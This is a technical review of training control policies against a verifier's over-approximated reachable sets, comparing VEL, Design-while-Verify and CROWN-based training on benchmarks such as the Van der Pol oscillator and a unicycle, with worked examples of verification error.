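# Training controllers against an over-approximated model to reduce verification error

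## Verified violations, actual violations and the error between them

A controller is a rule that turns the measured state of a physical system into an action, such as a thermostat or the neural network that keeps a quadrotor level. Engineers usually train a neural network controller in simulation by running it from many starting states and adjusting its parameters until the runs go well. Formal verification goes further and tries to prove that no starting state in a given set ever leads to an unsafe one. A controller can pass every simulation and still fail verification, either because it can actually lead to an unsafe state or because the verification program (the verifier) computes with sets of states that are larger than the sets the system can really reach.

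One response is to train the controller against the verifier. *Concrete training* optimises a controller on individual states and simulated trajectories. *Abstract training* optimises it on a quantity computed over *abstract states*, which are sets of concrete states, such as boxes, that the computation treats as single objects. This quantity is usually the verifier's own bounds, though one variant instead gives the controller the grid cell that contains the state. Abstract training is intended to lower both actual violations and the verifier's error, but whether it can do so depends on how the two are related.

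### The closed loop and its reachable sets

The controller π maps the state x to an action u = π(x), and the dynamics f give the next state from the current state and action. Together they form the closed loop, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)). The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time from a given set of starting states. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain how such sets prove safety. If the reachable set never overlaps the unsafe set, no run from those starting states can fail.

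*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes computing the exact reachable set as intractable in general for nonlinear dynamics with a neural network in the loop. Verifiers instead compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the true reachable set and usually more. They compute one for the first step, use it as the starting set for the second step, and so on. The method is sound if the containment holds at every step. When a sound over-approximation stays clear of the unsafe set, the true reachable set does too, but if the over-approximation touches the unsafe set, the system may or may not be able to get there.

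Training against any of these requires a number rather than a yes-or-no answer. Wang and Zhu (2023) define one in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*. For a requirement of the form a·x ≤ b, the loss of a single state is max(a·x − b, 0), which is zero exactly when the state meets the requirement. The loss of an abstract state is the largest loss of any concrete state inside it. They prove that if this abstract loss is zero over a whole run, the closed loop satisfies the specification.

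Three quantities follow, and it pays to keep them apart. The *actual violation* is the worst breach by any state the system can really reach. The *sampled violation* is the worst breach that turns up in simulation, and it can only underestimate the actual one, because simulation visits only some of the reachable states. The *certified violation* is the worst breach anywhere in the over-approximation, and it can only overestimate. So, always:

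sampled violation ≤ actual violation ≤ certified violation

The number of actual violations is what matters, but for most systems nobody can compute it, only lower and upper bounds on it. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) bounds the widths of a reachable set in the same way. The system is a simulated planar arm with ten joints, whose joint velocities are uncertain by 0.1 radians per second. When 100,000 sampled states were simulated for 100 steps, the tip of the arm spread over 0.48 in one direction and 0.63 in the other. The certified upper bounds were 0.84 and 1.23. Cutting the starting set into 512 pieces and bounding each separately reduced these to 0.74 and 0.90. The true widths lie between the sampled figures and these tighter bounds.

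Simulation can miss violations even when it starts from the right states. Wang and Zhu point out that a reinforcement learning algorithm samples the state only at the start and end of each control interval, so training misses any brief violation in between. In the other direction, they show an oscillator controller that passes extensive simulation, but their verifier cannot confirm that it reaches its target.

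In practice, verifiers bound the actual violation from both below and above. The tool in Li and colleagues' tutorial, α,β-CROWN, begins with a gradient-based search for a state that breaks the property. If it finds one, the property is false and the program stops. Otherwise, it computes a bound over the whole region, which may be enough to prove the property. If it isn't, the program uses *branch and bound*: it splits the region into smaller ones, which have tighter bounds, until it has proved the property on every piece or time runs out. An inconclusive answer means that the sampled violation is zero but the certified violation is still above zero.

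*Verification error* is the certified violation minus the actual violation. With θ for the controller's parameters,

certified(θ) = actual(θ) + error(θ)

This is true by definition, but it is useful because the second term also depends on θ. The same verifier can give tight bounds for one safe controller and bounds too loose to be useful for another. Concrete training optimises only a sampled estimate of the first term, and any effect on the error is incidental. Abstract training lowers the sum, which is what a proof requires, but the optimiser will accept somewhat worse actual performance if the bounds tighten by more. This loss is called *conservatism*, which means rejecting safe controllers, or settling for more cautious ones, because of verification error.

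### Where the error comes from

Some of the error comes from simplifying the network. A typical network alternates matrix multiplications, which a verifier can handle exactly, with simple nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, max(z, 0). The verifier replaces each nonlinear function with a *relaxation*, a simpler function or set that encloses it. Li and colleagues give the usual one for a ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number h. The upper bound is the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (h, h), and the lower bound is a line αz with α anywhere between 0 and 1. With inputs from −1 to 1, the upper bound is 0.5 when z is zero, where the true output is 0. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is itself a straight line there and the relaxation adds no error. This is one way the error depends on the controller's weights, which determine how many ReLUs have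 an input range that straddles zero. Sines and products in the dynamics also need relaxations, which likewise fit better when the input range is narrower.

*Bound propagation* passes these enclosures through the network layer by layer to bound its outputs. The crudest version tracks only an interval for each quantity. CROWN, a widely used linear version, works backwards from the output to express the bound as a linear function of the network's input.

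That difference matters because plain intervals lose the dependence between variables. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2. The way a formula is written can also change the computed range. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) illustrates this with (x₁ + x₂)², where both variables run from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives the correct range, 0 to 4, for this form. For the expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², it gives −2 to 4, because it treats the three terms as if they varied independently.

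In a closed loop, the action depends on the state. A verifier loses this dependence if it first bounds the network's output and then passes only an interval of possible actions to the dynamics. Any action in that interval can then occur in any state of the box, including an action meant for the opposite corner. Shen and Chou note that earlier tools often used intervals this way to connect their network and dynamics analyses, which can amplify conservatism over long horizons. Their tool keeps a linear link between the two analyses.

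Jafarpour and colleagues show that this error can be severe even without a neural network. They take a stable linear system with two state variables and add a linear feedback controller that pulls it to the origin faster. They then analyze this same system and controller in three ways, each time looking for a box around the origin that no trajectory leaves. An analysis that uses only the range of the controller's output cannot certify any box, because on the upper edge the largest action in the range would push the state out, although the controller would never take that action there. Bounding the controller separately on each edge captures some of the action's dependence on the state and certifies every box whose width-to-height ratio lies between 1/2 and 5/4. Substituting the controller's formula into the dynamics extends the upper limit to 5/2.

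Error also builds up over time, because each step starts from the previous enclosure and any surplus becomes part of the next starting set. If the enclosure's shape doesn't fit the true set, the enclosure can grow even when the bound at every step is the tightest that shape allows. This is the *wrapping effect*. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, uses the simplest case, a map that rotates the plane by 45 degrees. If we rotate a square, draw the smallest upright square around the result, and repeat, each round multiplies the width of the enclosure by √2. After eight rounds, the true set is the original square again, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide, even though no step used a relaxation.

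*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) treats the choice of set shape separately from the tightness of the relaxations. More flexible shapes fit the true reachable set more closely but require more computation per step, and splitting the starting set reduces the error from relaxation.

In a real system these errors amplify each other and are hard to separate. Shen and Chou measured their combined effect for a quadrotor under a neural network controller by dividing the certified volume by the volume of a densely sampled set. The median ratio was 1.9 at their base horizon and 18.6 at five times that length. Splitting the starting set into eight along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the median at the longer horizon to 6.2. The ratios exclude runs in which the certified volume became infinite (42% of runs without splitting and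 24% with it), so they understate the error at long horizons.

### A one-dimensional example

This invented example is small enough to work by hand. The state is a single number x, the dynamics are x′ = x + u, and the controller is u = −kx with one parameter k. The system starts with x between −0.1 and 0.1 and runs for three steps. It is safe if |x| ≤ 0.2 throughout.

Substituting the controller gives x′ = (1 − k)x, so the true half-width after three steps is 0.1·|1 − k|³. If x lies between −w and w, a verifier that bounds x and u separately puts u between −kw and kw for k ≥ 0. Adding the two intervals gives a half-width of (1 + k)w, which loses the minus sign that makes the controller work. After three steps, the certified half-width is 0.1·(1 + k)³.

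| k | True half-width | Certified half-width | Actual violation | Certified violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0512 | 0.1728 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.3375 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

Concrete training that minimises the true width ends at k = 1, which brings every state to zero in one step. This is the best controller available, but it has the worst certificate in the table. Abstract training that minimises the certified width ends at k = 0, a controller that is provably safe but useless because it does nothing.

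A milder abstract objective does better. Requiring only zero certified violation means that 0.1·(1 + k)³ ≤ 0.2, which allows any k from 0 to about 0.26. A second objective that rewards getting close to zero could then push k to the top of that range, where the true half-width is about 0.04. That is better than doing nothing but still well short of k = 1. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the loss penalises the size of the sets or only their overlap with the unsafe region. Shen and Chou penalise size, but they add the penalty to an ordinary tracking or prediction loss, and that loss keeps the controller from the equivalent of k = 0.

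The error in this example comes entirely from losing the dependence between x and u, compounded over three steps. There is no relaxation error because everything is linear, and no geometric wrapping because an interval fits a one-dimensional set exactly. A verifier that tracks u = −kx has no error here for any k. Minimising its certified width gives k = 1, the same answer as concrete training, so the useless controller resulted from the choice of verifier.

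### What a fair comparison needs

If a controller trained on the over-approximated model has a smaller certified violation than one trained on concrete trajectories, the difference can be attributed to the training method only if both controllers have the same architecture and were trained with the same amount of compute. Architecture matters because small or smooth networks are easier to bound however they are trained. Compute matters because propagating a set usually takes more of it than simulating one trajectory. Equal numbers of training steps would therefore give the concrete controller less compute, when the extra could have been used for more samples or a harder search for failures.

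Both controllers must also be checked by the same final verifier with the same settings. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting the input into eight pieces reduced the certified volume from 91.9 to 27.6, and 20 steps of gradient-based refinement reduced it to 18.2, solely because the check was more thorough. We may therefore learn very little about the controllers by comparing certified figures from different verifiers, or from one verifier with different time limits.

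Finally, a study should report the sampled violation next to the certified one. The gap between them includes both the verification error and whatever the sampling missed, so the amount of sampling matters. Shen and Chou's comparison of regular and certified training comes close to this standard, reporting ordinary task performance, certified volume and sampled volume side by side over 1,000 random starting sets. But its sampled volumes use only 64 starting states per set, compared with 100,000 samples for the arm, so some of the remaining gap may be reachable states that the samples didn't hit. If the certified figure falls while a well-sampled one holds steady, the verification error has probably shrunk. If the sampled figure rises at the same time, the controller has become less safe in exchange for being easier to verify. Violations alone can hide this because they can't fall below zero.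 Every actual violation in the table above is zero, both for the controller that does nothing and for the one that works perfectly, so only the widths distinguish them.

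## Optimising on the output of a reachability analyser: the VEL system

The oscillator controller that passes simulation but not verification comes from Wang and Zhu's work on VEL, a system that trains controllers directly on a verifier's output. The oscillator is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u

The dots denote rates of change and u is the controller's action. The system starts in a box 0.02 wide around (−0.5, 0.5). It has 120 control steps of 0.05 seconds to reach a box 0.1 wide around the origin. On the way it must avoid the rectangle where x₁ is between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.35.

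The controller is a short program whose action is 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35 if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 is at least zero, and 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71 otherwise. The second formula applies at the start and steers the state away from the obstacle, then the first brings it to the target. A reinforcement learning algorithm found both the program's structure and its numbers by concrete training. The verifier's sets keep growing over the run, and the last one extends outside the target box.

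Wang and Zhu suggest that a failure like this can have three causes: the controller may really be unsafe from some starting state, the verifier may have added states that the system can't reach, or the system may break the requirement briefly between two control steps. They argue that training on concrete counterexamples may therefore work badly, because these don't show approximation error or anything that happens between steps. This seems too strong for violations between steps, which are real and could be found by a simulator that recorded the state more often, whereas approximation error never appears in simulation.

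VEL optimises in the "proof space", the abstract states that the verifier computes. All three causes raise the same number there, and training can lower it without anyone having to work out which cause is responsible. The system first appeared in 2022 as Marvel, in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification*.

### From sets to a loss

VEL gets its sets from Flow*, an existing analyser for systems described by differential equations. Flow* represents a set of states by a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's error. The polynomial can follow the curved shape of the true set and preserve the link between state and action that plain intervals lose. A *flowpipe* is a sequence of Taylor models that covers every moment of a run.

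For each control step, Flow* first computes the set of states at the start of the step. VEL passes this set through the controller's formula to get a Taylor model of the actions the controller could choose. Flow* then follows the differential equation for 0.05 seconds from those states under those actions, and encloses every state the system passes through.

The if-then-else makes the program jump between formulas, so it isn't differentiable. VEL replaces the jump with a weighted average of the two formulas, and the weight on the "then" formula rises from 0 to 1 as the condition goes from clearly false to clearly true. The proof applies to this blended controller, so that is the one to deploy.

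To turn the flowpipe into a loss, VEL starts from the single-state loss in the previous section, max(a·x − b, 0). When a specification joins two requirements with "and", the loss is the larger of their losses, since both have to be zero. With "or", it is the smaller, since only one has to be zero. For each abstract state, VEL computes the worst loss over a box drawn around the Taylor model. It uses the box only for the loss and starts the next control step from the Taylor model itself, so any slack in the box doesn't accumulate.

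For a whole run with abstract states S₁ to S_T, the loss is

max( loss of S_T against the target, largest loss of any Sᵢ against the safety requirement )

For instance, if the oscillator's flowpipe avoids the obstacle but its last box extends to x₁ = 0.08, the loss is 0.03, because the target ends at 0.05.

This is the certified violation, except that missing the target now counts as a violation too. By the theorem in the previous section, zero loss proves the specification. It also proves something stronger, because the specification constrains only the states at control steps and the boxes also cover the time in between. The last box covers the whole final step, so the system has to be in the target for all of the last 0.05 seconds.

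### An extra error from "or"

The rule for "or" adds its own error. The exact worst loss comes from taking the smaller loss at each state and then finding the largest of these over the box. VEL instead finds the worst loss for each requirement over the whole box and then takes the smaller of those. The result can't be too low, so the theorem still holds, but it can be too high.

VEL's loss can be positive even when every state in a box satisfies the requirement. For example, every number satisfies "x ≤ 0.6 or x ≥ 0.4". On the box from 0 to 1, the worst state for x ≤ 0.6 is x = 1 and the worst state for x ≥ 0.4 is x = 0, each with a loss of 0.4, so VEL's loss is 0.4. Splitting the box at 0.5 would fix this, because the left half satisfies x ≤ 0.6 and the right half satisfies x ≥ 0.4, but VEL's training loop has no splitting step.

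This rule probably did little harm in Wang and Zhu's experiments. Only two of their 14 benchmarks, the oscillator and a hill-climbing car, have an "or" in the specification, and in both the rule never gives a safe box a positive loss. In the oscillator, the obstacle and the abstract state are both boxes, so if they don't overlap, the abstract state lies entirely to the left of the obstacle, to the right of it, below it or above it. One of the four alternatives (x₁ ≤ −0.3, x₁ ≥ −0.25, x₂ ≤ 0.2, x₂ ≥ 0.35) then holds for the whole abstract state, and the loss is zero. The rule causes trouble when the alternatives overlap, as in the example above, or when obstacles have slanted sides.

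The rule can still make a loss too large when it is rightly above zero. A box from −0.4 to −0.2 in x₁ and from 0.1 to 0.4 in x₂ covers the whole obstacle. The obstacle is 0.05 wide, so no state can be more than 0.025 deep inside it, yet VEL's loss is 0.1, the distance the box would have to move left to clear it. The larger value is arguably better for training, because the exact loss would stay at 0.025 however large the box became, and a controller that shrank the box a little would not reduce it.

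### Estimating a gradient from reachability runs

To reduce the loss by gradient descent, VEL needs to find out how it changes with the controller's parameters θ, and Flow* can't supply that derivative. VEL therefore treats the verifier as a black box. It draws a random direction ω in parameter space, runs the whole reachability analysis on two slightly altered controllers, θ + νω and θ − νω, and compares their losses. Averaging over N random directions gives the estimate

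gradient ≈ (1/N) Σₖ ωₖ · [L(θ + νωₖ) − L(θ − νωₖ)] / ν

and VEL moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Each update costs 2N reachability runs, plus one to check whether the current controller already passes. A concrete method could use the same estimator with 2N simulations, which are usually far cheaper. Averaging over perturbations also smooths out small jumps in the loss. However, the estimate gets noisier as the number of parameters grows, which is another argument for small programs.

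Suppose we run such a loop on the one-dimensional example from the previous section, starting from the best controller, k = 1, which concrete training has already found. Its certified violation under the crude verifier is 0.6. With ν = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 and ω fixed at 1, five updates take k through 0.76, 0.57, 0.42 and 0.30 to 0.23. The loss is then zero, so the loop stops. The controller is now provably safe, but its true half-width after three steps has risen from 0 to 0.046.

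VEL's loop has no reward term to counter this kind of drift. Including a target as well as an obstacle in the specification limits the drift, as does stopping training at the first proof instead of continuing to shrink the sets.

The loss is not guaranteed to reach zero. Wang and Zhu note that verification is undecidable in general, so the loop may settle at a positive loss, leaving the user with neither a proof nor a real counterexample. The estimated gradient may also be too poor to learn from. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) reports this problem with a similar method on a unicycle.

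### Fourteen benchmarks

For each benchmark, Wang and Zhu first trained a program by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching goal states and penalties for unsafe ones, and then ran the verifier. Seven of the 14 programs passed immediately, including those for a pendulum and a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole). Most of these seven took less than ten seconds to verify, but the one for the hill-climbing car took 233 seconds. The other seven had done well in tests but failed verification, and passed only after VEL's loop had adjusted them.

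| Benchmark | Verifying the final controller (s) | Whole run of VEL (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (two-variable test system) | 27.32 | 86.57 | 3 |
| B5 (three-variable test system) | 0.64 | 2.01 | 3 |
| Oscillator | 1.74 | 25.72 | 15 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.56 | 196.03 | 35 |
| Quadrotor | 2.21 | 16.54 | 7 |
| Unicycle | 0.75 | 16.52 | 22 |
| Tora (a cart on a spring), infinite horizon | 0.86 | 150.86 | 175 |

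The last column divides the time for the whole run by the time for a single verification. This gives only a rough idea of how much more work it takes to train for a proof than to check one, because verification time changes with the controller, and verifications for different perturbations could run in parallel. The loop took under four minutes on every benchmark. Wang and Zhu also plot the loss, averaged over five random seeds, for every benchmark in the table except B5, and it falls to zero in all six plots.

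These times depend on the controllers being small. For comparison, Wang and Zhu trained neural networks for the same tasks, mostly with two or three hidden layers of about 20 neurons, and tested them with two neural-network verifiers, ReachNN* and Verisig. Neither gave a conclusive result on the infinite-horizon oscillator, the infinite-horizon Tora or the cart-pole. On cruise control, Verisig needed 1,512 seconds for one verification, and on the finite-horizon Tora, ReachNN* took over 13,000 seconds to compute reachable sets that were too loose to use. Verisig did verify the hill-climbing car's network in 52 seconds, much faster than VEL verified the program. But a training loop that needs 2N verifications per update would be too slow if many of them took 25 minutes, as the one on cruise control did.

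The results are weaker evidence than they seem that abstract training narrows the gap between certified and actual violation. Wang and Zhu attribute the seven initial failures to approximation error because the controllers had tested well. That is plausible, but good tests don't rule out a rare real failure or a brief one between control steps. At the end, the certified violation was zero, so the actual violation and the verification error were zero as well. At the start, the certified violation was positive, but nobody measured how much of it was real. Without that measurement, it is unclear whether the loop mainly repaired bad controllers or mainly made good ones easier to verify.

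A concrete arm would have helped to separate these. Wang and Zhu could have continued reinforcement learning on the seven failed programs for the same amount of time, sampling states between control steps and training further on any counterexamples, and then verified the results. Without this arm, the closest thing to a baseline is the initial training, which produced verifiable controllers in half the cases.

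### Neural networks in the same kind of loop

Wang, Huang and colleagues, a different group from VEL's despite the surnames, had already trained neural networks this way in *Design-while-Verify* (2022), which first circulated in 2021. They call the approach verification in the loop. Their network verifiers, ReachNN and POLAR, approximate the network by a polynomial and add an interval for the error. Like VEL, the method perturbs the parameters in both directions and compares the results, but it starts from random parameters rather than a controller that already works in simulation.

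It also measures success differently. One option is a pair of geometric distances. The safety distance is minus the size of the overlap if the reachable set overlaps the unsafe set, and otherwise the shortest gap between the two sets. The goal distance is the size of the overlap if the reachable set overlaps the goal set, and otherwise minus the shortest gap. Training increases the sum of both distances. Unlike VEL's loss, these distances keep improving as the margin widens after the requirement has been met, although in practice training stops at that point.

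The alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the contents of one set must move to turn it into another. The method treats the final reachable set, the goal and the unsafe set as uniform distributions, and moves the reachable set closer to the goal and further from the unsafe set.

An overlap between the computed reachable set and the goal doesn't show that every starting state reaches the goal, or even that any does, because the computed set is an over-approximation. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which divides the starting set into pieces and keeps those whose computed reachable set lies entirely inside the goal at some moment. The final guarantee covers only the pieces kept.

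On the same oscillator, the network trained with the Wasserstein distance has a guarantee for the whole starting set. The one trained with the geometric distances has a guarantee only for x₁ between −0.502 and −0.49, which is 60% of the set. Yet when Wang and colleagues simulated 500 random starts from the whole set, all of them avoided the obstacle and reached the goal. The network therefore probably works on the other 40% too, and the missing guarantee is most likely due to verification error.

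They compare their controllers with controllers trained on concrete states with the reinforcement learning methods DDPG and SVG. The table shows results for the two systems with neural network controllers. Where the verification-in-the-loop runs differ, it gives the range over both distance measures and both verifiers.

| System and method | Updates to converge | Safe in simulation | Reached goal in simulation | Verifier's answer |
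|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, SVG | 388 | 98.2% | 98.2% | unsafe |
| Oscillator, DDPG | 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | unknown |
| Oscillator, verification in the loop | 9–12 | 100% | 100% | proved |
| Three-variable system, SVG | 295 | 100% | 100% | proved |
| Three-variable system, DDPG | 9,000 | 96% | 3.6% | unsafe |
| Three-variable system, verification in the loop | 6–42 | 100% | 100% | proved |

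Abstract training clearly does better here, but mostly against controllers with real faults. Three of the four concrete controllers failed in simulation, so no sound verifier could have certified them. The fourth passed every simulation and was also verified. None of the four was a good controller that failed verification because of approximation error, which is the case abstract training is supposed to help with. Weak baselines may explain part of the difference, since one DDPG controller reached its goal in only 3.6% of runs and had hardly learned the task.

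The update counts are also a misleading measure of training time. On the oscillator, an update took an average of 516 seconds with ReachNN and 72 with POLAR, so nine updates take about 77 minutes with ReachNN and 11 with POLAR. Wang and colleagues also tried a tighter setting of ReachNN, which reduced the number of updates from about nine to seven but raised the time for each to nearly 780 seconds, so the total grew to about 91 minutes. The tighter sets made each update slightly more effective, but not enough to offset the extra time.

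### Extending the proof to an infinite horizon

A flowpipe covers only a fixed number of steps, so VEL handles tasks that never end by applying the same proof repeatedly. On the pendulum, it shows that every run that starts with the angle and angular velocity both between −0.1 and 0.1 is safe and ends in that same region. The proof then applies again from there, so the pendulum stays safe indefinitely.

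*Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (Wang and Zhu, 2025) extended this to tasks with several stages, such as driving a car back and forth between two hilltops. Its system, VEL-∞, turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are the subtasks of getting from one region to the next. It trains and verifies a controller for every subtask it needs, and looks for the cycle that takes the fewest steps. After verifying a subtask, it shrinks the next starting region to the box of states that are reachable according to the verifier, so the next controller has fewer states to cover.

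The controllers begin as neural networks, but VEL-∞ doesn't try to verify those. It trains a simpler controller to imitate each network, with a separate linear formula for every time step:

π(s, t) = W(t)·s + b(t)

The technique comes from Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, which reuses VEL's abstract loss and its estimated gradient. Training minimises

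(difference from the network's actions) + λ · (abstract loss)

and raises λ in proportion to the abstract loss after every update. The pressure to become verifiable therefore keeps growing for as long as the proof fails. Here the imitation term does what nothing in VEL's loop did: it holds the controller close to one that performs well. How much performance this protects depends on how good the network was and how far the controller has to move away from it.

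The linear controller sometimes improves on the neural network it is trained to imitate by departing from it. In one test, an agent has to circle through four rooms without touching the walls. The neural network for one leg of the route hits a wall in simulation, while the linear controller provably completes the loop. Here the abstract loss corrected a real violation, which ordinary simulation had already exposed.

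Closing a cycle keeps verification error from accumulating indefinitely, because each lap starts again from the same region. The cycle closes only if the certified set at the end of the lap fits inside the set at the beginning, so the controller has to pull states together faster than the verifier's error spreads them apart. The crude verifier in the one-dimensional example multiplies the set's width by 1 + k at every step, so it could close a cycle only for k = 0, when the controller does nothing. A verifier that tracks u = −kx multiplies the width by |1 − k|, so it could close one for any k between 0 and 2.

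Wang and Zhu tested VEL-∞ on eight tasks against five reinforcement learning methods, none of which provides a proof. They scored each controller by how often it returned to its goal, with later visits counting for less. VEL-∞ found provably correct controllers for all eight tasks and needed the fewest environment steps on seven. For a quadrotor flying a circuit of three to six points, the number of steps grew linearly with the number of legs. Environment steps don't include the reachability runs, so these figures leave out the computation needed for the proofs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of abstract training from that of dividing the task into subtasks. This division probably accounts for much of the advantage over methods that learn the whole task at once.

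VEL-∞ also needs the equations of the system in advance and a fixed bound on any disturbance.

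## Training through differentiable reachable sets: a unicycle and quadrotors

VEL perturbs the controller and reruns the analyser because Flow* can't supply a derivative. CROWN's bounds can be differentiated because they are formulas in the network's weights, built from matrix products and the lines that enclose each ReLU. For example, the upper line for a ReLU with inputs from ℓ to h has slope h/(h − ℓ), and both ℓ and h depend on the weights of earlier layers. Backpropagation can therefore compute how each weight moves the edges of the reachable set. One pass takes a few times as long as computing the bounds, regardless of the number of weights.

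Backpropagating through the reachable set makes larger controllers practical. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the first version of *Design-while-Verify*, used estimated gradients to train an oscillator controller with two hidden neurons and nine parameters. Chaudhury and colleagues backpropagated through CROWN to train a unicycle controller with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons and 1,170 parameters. Their gradient is the exact derivative of the certified loss, but it doesn't separate the actual violation from the verification error.

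### Reachable boxes and the loss

Chaudhury and colleagues want controllers that a fast verifier can check while the robot is running, since its goal and obstacles may change. They therefore train against that verifier from the start. The verifier uses CROWN, which takes a box of possible states, analyses the controller and the dynamics together, and returns a box that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives a box for each time step. The joint analysis keeps the link between state and action within a step, but drawing a new box after every step discards any link between the state variables and causes the wrapping effect.

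The loss is a weighted sum of terms, all computed from the boxes and added up over the run:

- **Goal distance:** the distance from the centre of the box to the centre of the goal.
- **Overlap:** the volume that the box shares with the goal or with an obstacle.
- **Volume:** the product of the box's widths.
- **Invariance:** how far the box's lower and upper corners move between one step and the next, counted only from a chosen step onwards.

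Suppose the goal is the square from 6.5 to 7.5 in both directions, and the box runs from 6 to 7.2 in x and from 6.8 to 7.6 in y. Ignoring the heading, the goal distance is 0.45, the overlap is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the volume is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Training minimises the loss, so overlap with an obstacle needs a positive weight and overlap with the goal a negative one. (The weights printed for the first unicycle experiment have the opposite signs. This is presumably a slip, because the trained controller avoids the obstacles.)

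Some of these terms are crude. The overlap with an obstacle is zero until the box touches it, so the term does not penalize near misses. Overlap with the goal rewards large boxes, since a box that fills the goal square scores 1 and a box 0.2 wide in the middle of it scores 0.04. The volume term counteracts this, but it can favor long, thin boxes. A box 2 long and 0.01 wide has half the volume of one that is 0.2 wide each way, although it is far more likely to reach an obstacle.

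A VEL loss of zero proves that the specification holds. No value of this loss proves that, so the boxes must be checked separately against the goal and the obstacles after training.

### Three ways to train a unicycle controller

The unicycle's state is its position and heading, and the controller chooses its speed and turning rate. The unicycle starts within 0.1 of the point (0, 1) in each dimension and has to reach a goal centred at (7, 7), past obstacles centred at (2, 4) and (8, 2).

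Chaudhury and colleagues tried three approaches. A neural network trained with estimated gradients was sensitive to where the unicycle started and performed poorly. An affine controller trained through CROWN did better than that network. Its actions are a linear function of the state plus a constant. It reached the goal but then drove past it. Its simulated runs avoided both obstacles, but its certified boxes overlapped one, so there was no proof that it would always avoid them. A neural network trained through CROWN reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes cleared both obstacles.

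The affine controller failed even though it has only eight parameters and no ReLUs, so CROWN represents it exactly. All of its verification error must come from the sines, cosines and products in the dynamics and from redrawing the box at every step. The neural network adds its own relaxation error but still got a usable certificate. Presumably its extra flexibility let it take a route, or pull the states together along the way, so that the error from the dynamics stayed small or did less harm. A simpler controller is easier to bound at each step, but it doesn't guarantee a tighter closed-loop reachable set.

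The comparison between estimated and exact gradients is less controlled because the two methods used slightly different loss functions. On the Van der Pol oscillator, where estimated gradients did work, training took 187.60 seconds with estimated gradients and 44.52 seconds with exact gradients through CROWN. This roughly fourfold speedup comes from one small system.

### Similar behaviour with tighter bounds

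In another experiment that bears directly on verification error, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two unicycle controllers for the same task, changing only the weight on the volume term (4 for one, 0.05 for the other). In simulation, the two controllers behaved almost identically and their sampled reachable sets nearly coincided, but the certified boxes were much tighter for the controller with the larger weight.

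The size of a certified set is the size of the true set plus the over-approximation error. If the true sets are nearly the same, almost all of the reduction in certified size must come from a smaller error. Neither VEL's benchmarks nor those of *Design-while-Verify* support this inference, because they don't compare controllers that behave alike. Here the actual behaviour hardly changed, and tightening the bounds reduced performance little or not at all.

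It may seem odd that two controllers can act alike and have such different bounds. The one-dimensional example from the first section shows how. Its best controller is u = −x, with x starting between −0.1 and 0.1, and here are two small networks that compute it:

A: u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

B: u = ReLU(1 − x) − 1

Networks A and B both output u = −x over the whole starting set, so the next state is always zero. In network A, the inputs to both ReLUs straddle zero, and even with the best choice of lower lines, CROWN can only bound the next state between −0.05 and 0.05. In network B, the ReLU's input stays between 0.9 and 1.1, where the relaxation is exact, so CROWN's bounds on the next state are both zero. Concrete training does not favour either network because they output the same action in every state, but a volume penalty favours B because its computed reachable set is smaller.

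The evidence is still thin. Chaudhury and colleagues show the result for one system, in a figure, and don't report the sizes of the sets or repeat the training from other random starts. The task has no obstacle term, so they compare the size of the sets rather than certified violations. Both controllers were also trained on over-approximated sets, since the smaller volume weight isn't zero and the goal terms are computed from boxes too. The experiment therefore shows the effect of penalizing volume more heavily, and a controller trained only on trajectories could have looser bounds than either.

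A verifier that does more computation might also close much of the gap. Chaudhury and colleagues argue that getting equally tight bounds for the controller with the smaller weight would take far more computation, such as branch and bound, but they don't measure how much. If splitting the starting set into a few pieces were enough, the volume penalty would mainly save time. That would still be useful for their purpose, because a verifier that runs during operation has little time.

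### An invariant set and a simplified quadrotor

The certified boxes may keep growing even when simulated runs settle near the goal, which prevents a proof that the system stays there. The invariance term is meant to prevent this growth. As in VEL's infinite-horizon proofs, showing that the box at one step contains the box at the next is enough to prove that the system stays near the goal. The term only encourages successive boxes to be similar, so containment must be checked separately. If the next box is very slightly larger, the loss is tiny but the proof still fails.

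In the test of this term, the unicycle started in a square 1 wide, with a heading anywhere from 0 to 30 degrees, and drove to a goal at (12, 0) that was also a square 1 wide. The box at step 23 fitted inside the box at step 22, which proves that the unicycle stays in the step 22 box forever. That box runs from 8.417 to 13.911 in x and from −0.553 to 0.458 in y, so it is about as long as the goal in y but more than five times as long in x. It may be this long partly because the weights listed for this experiment don't include one for volume.

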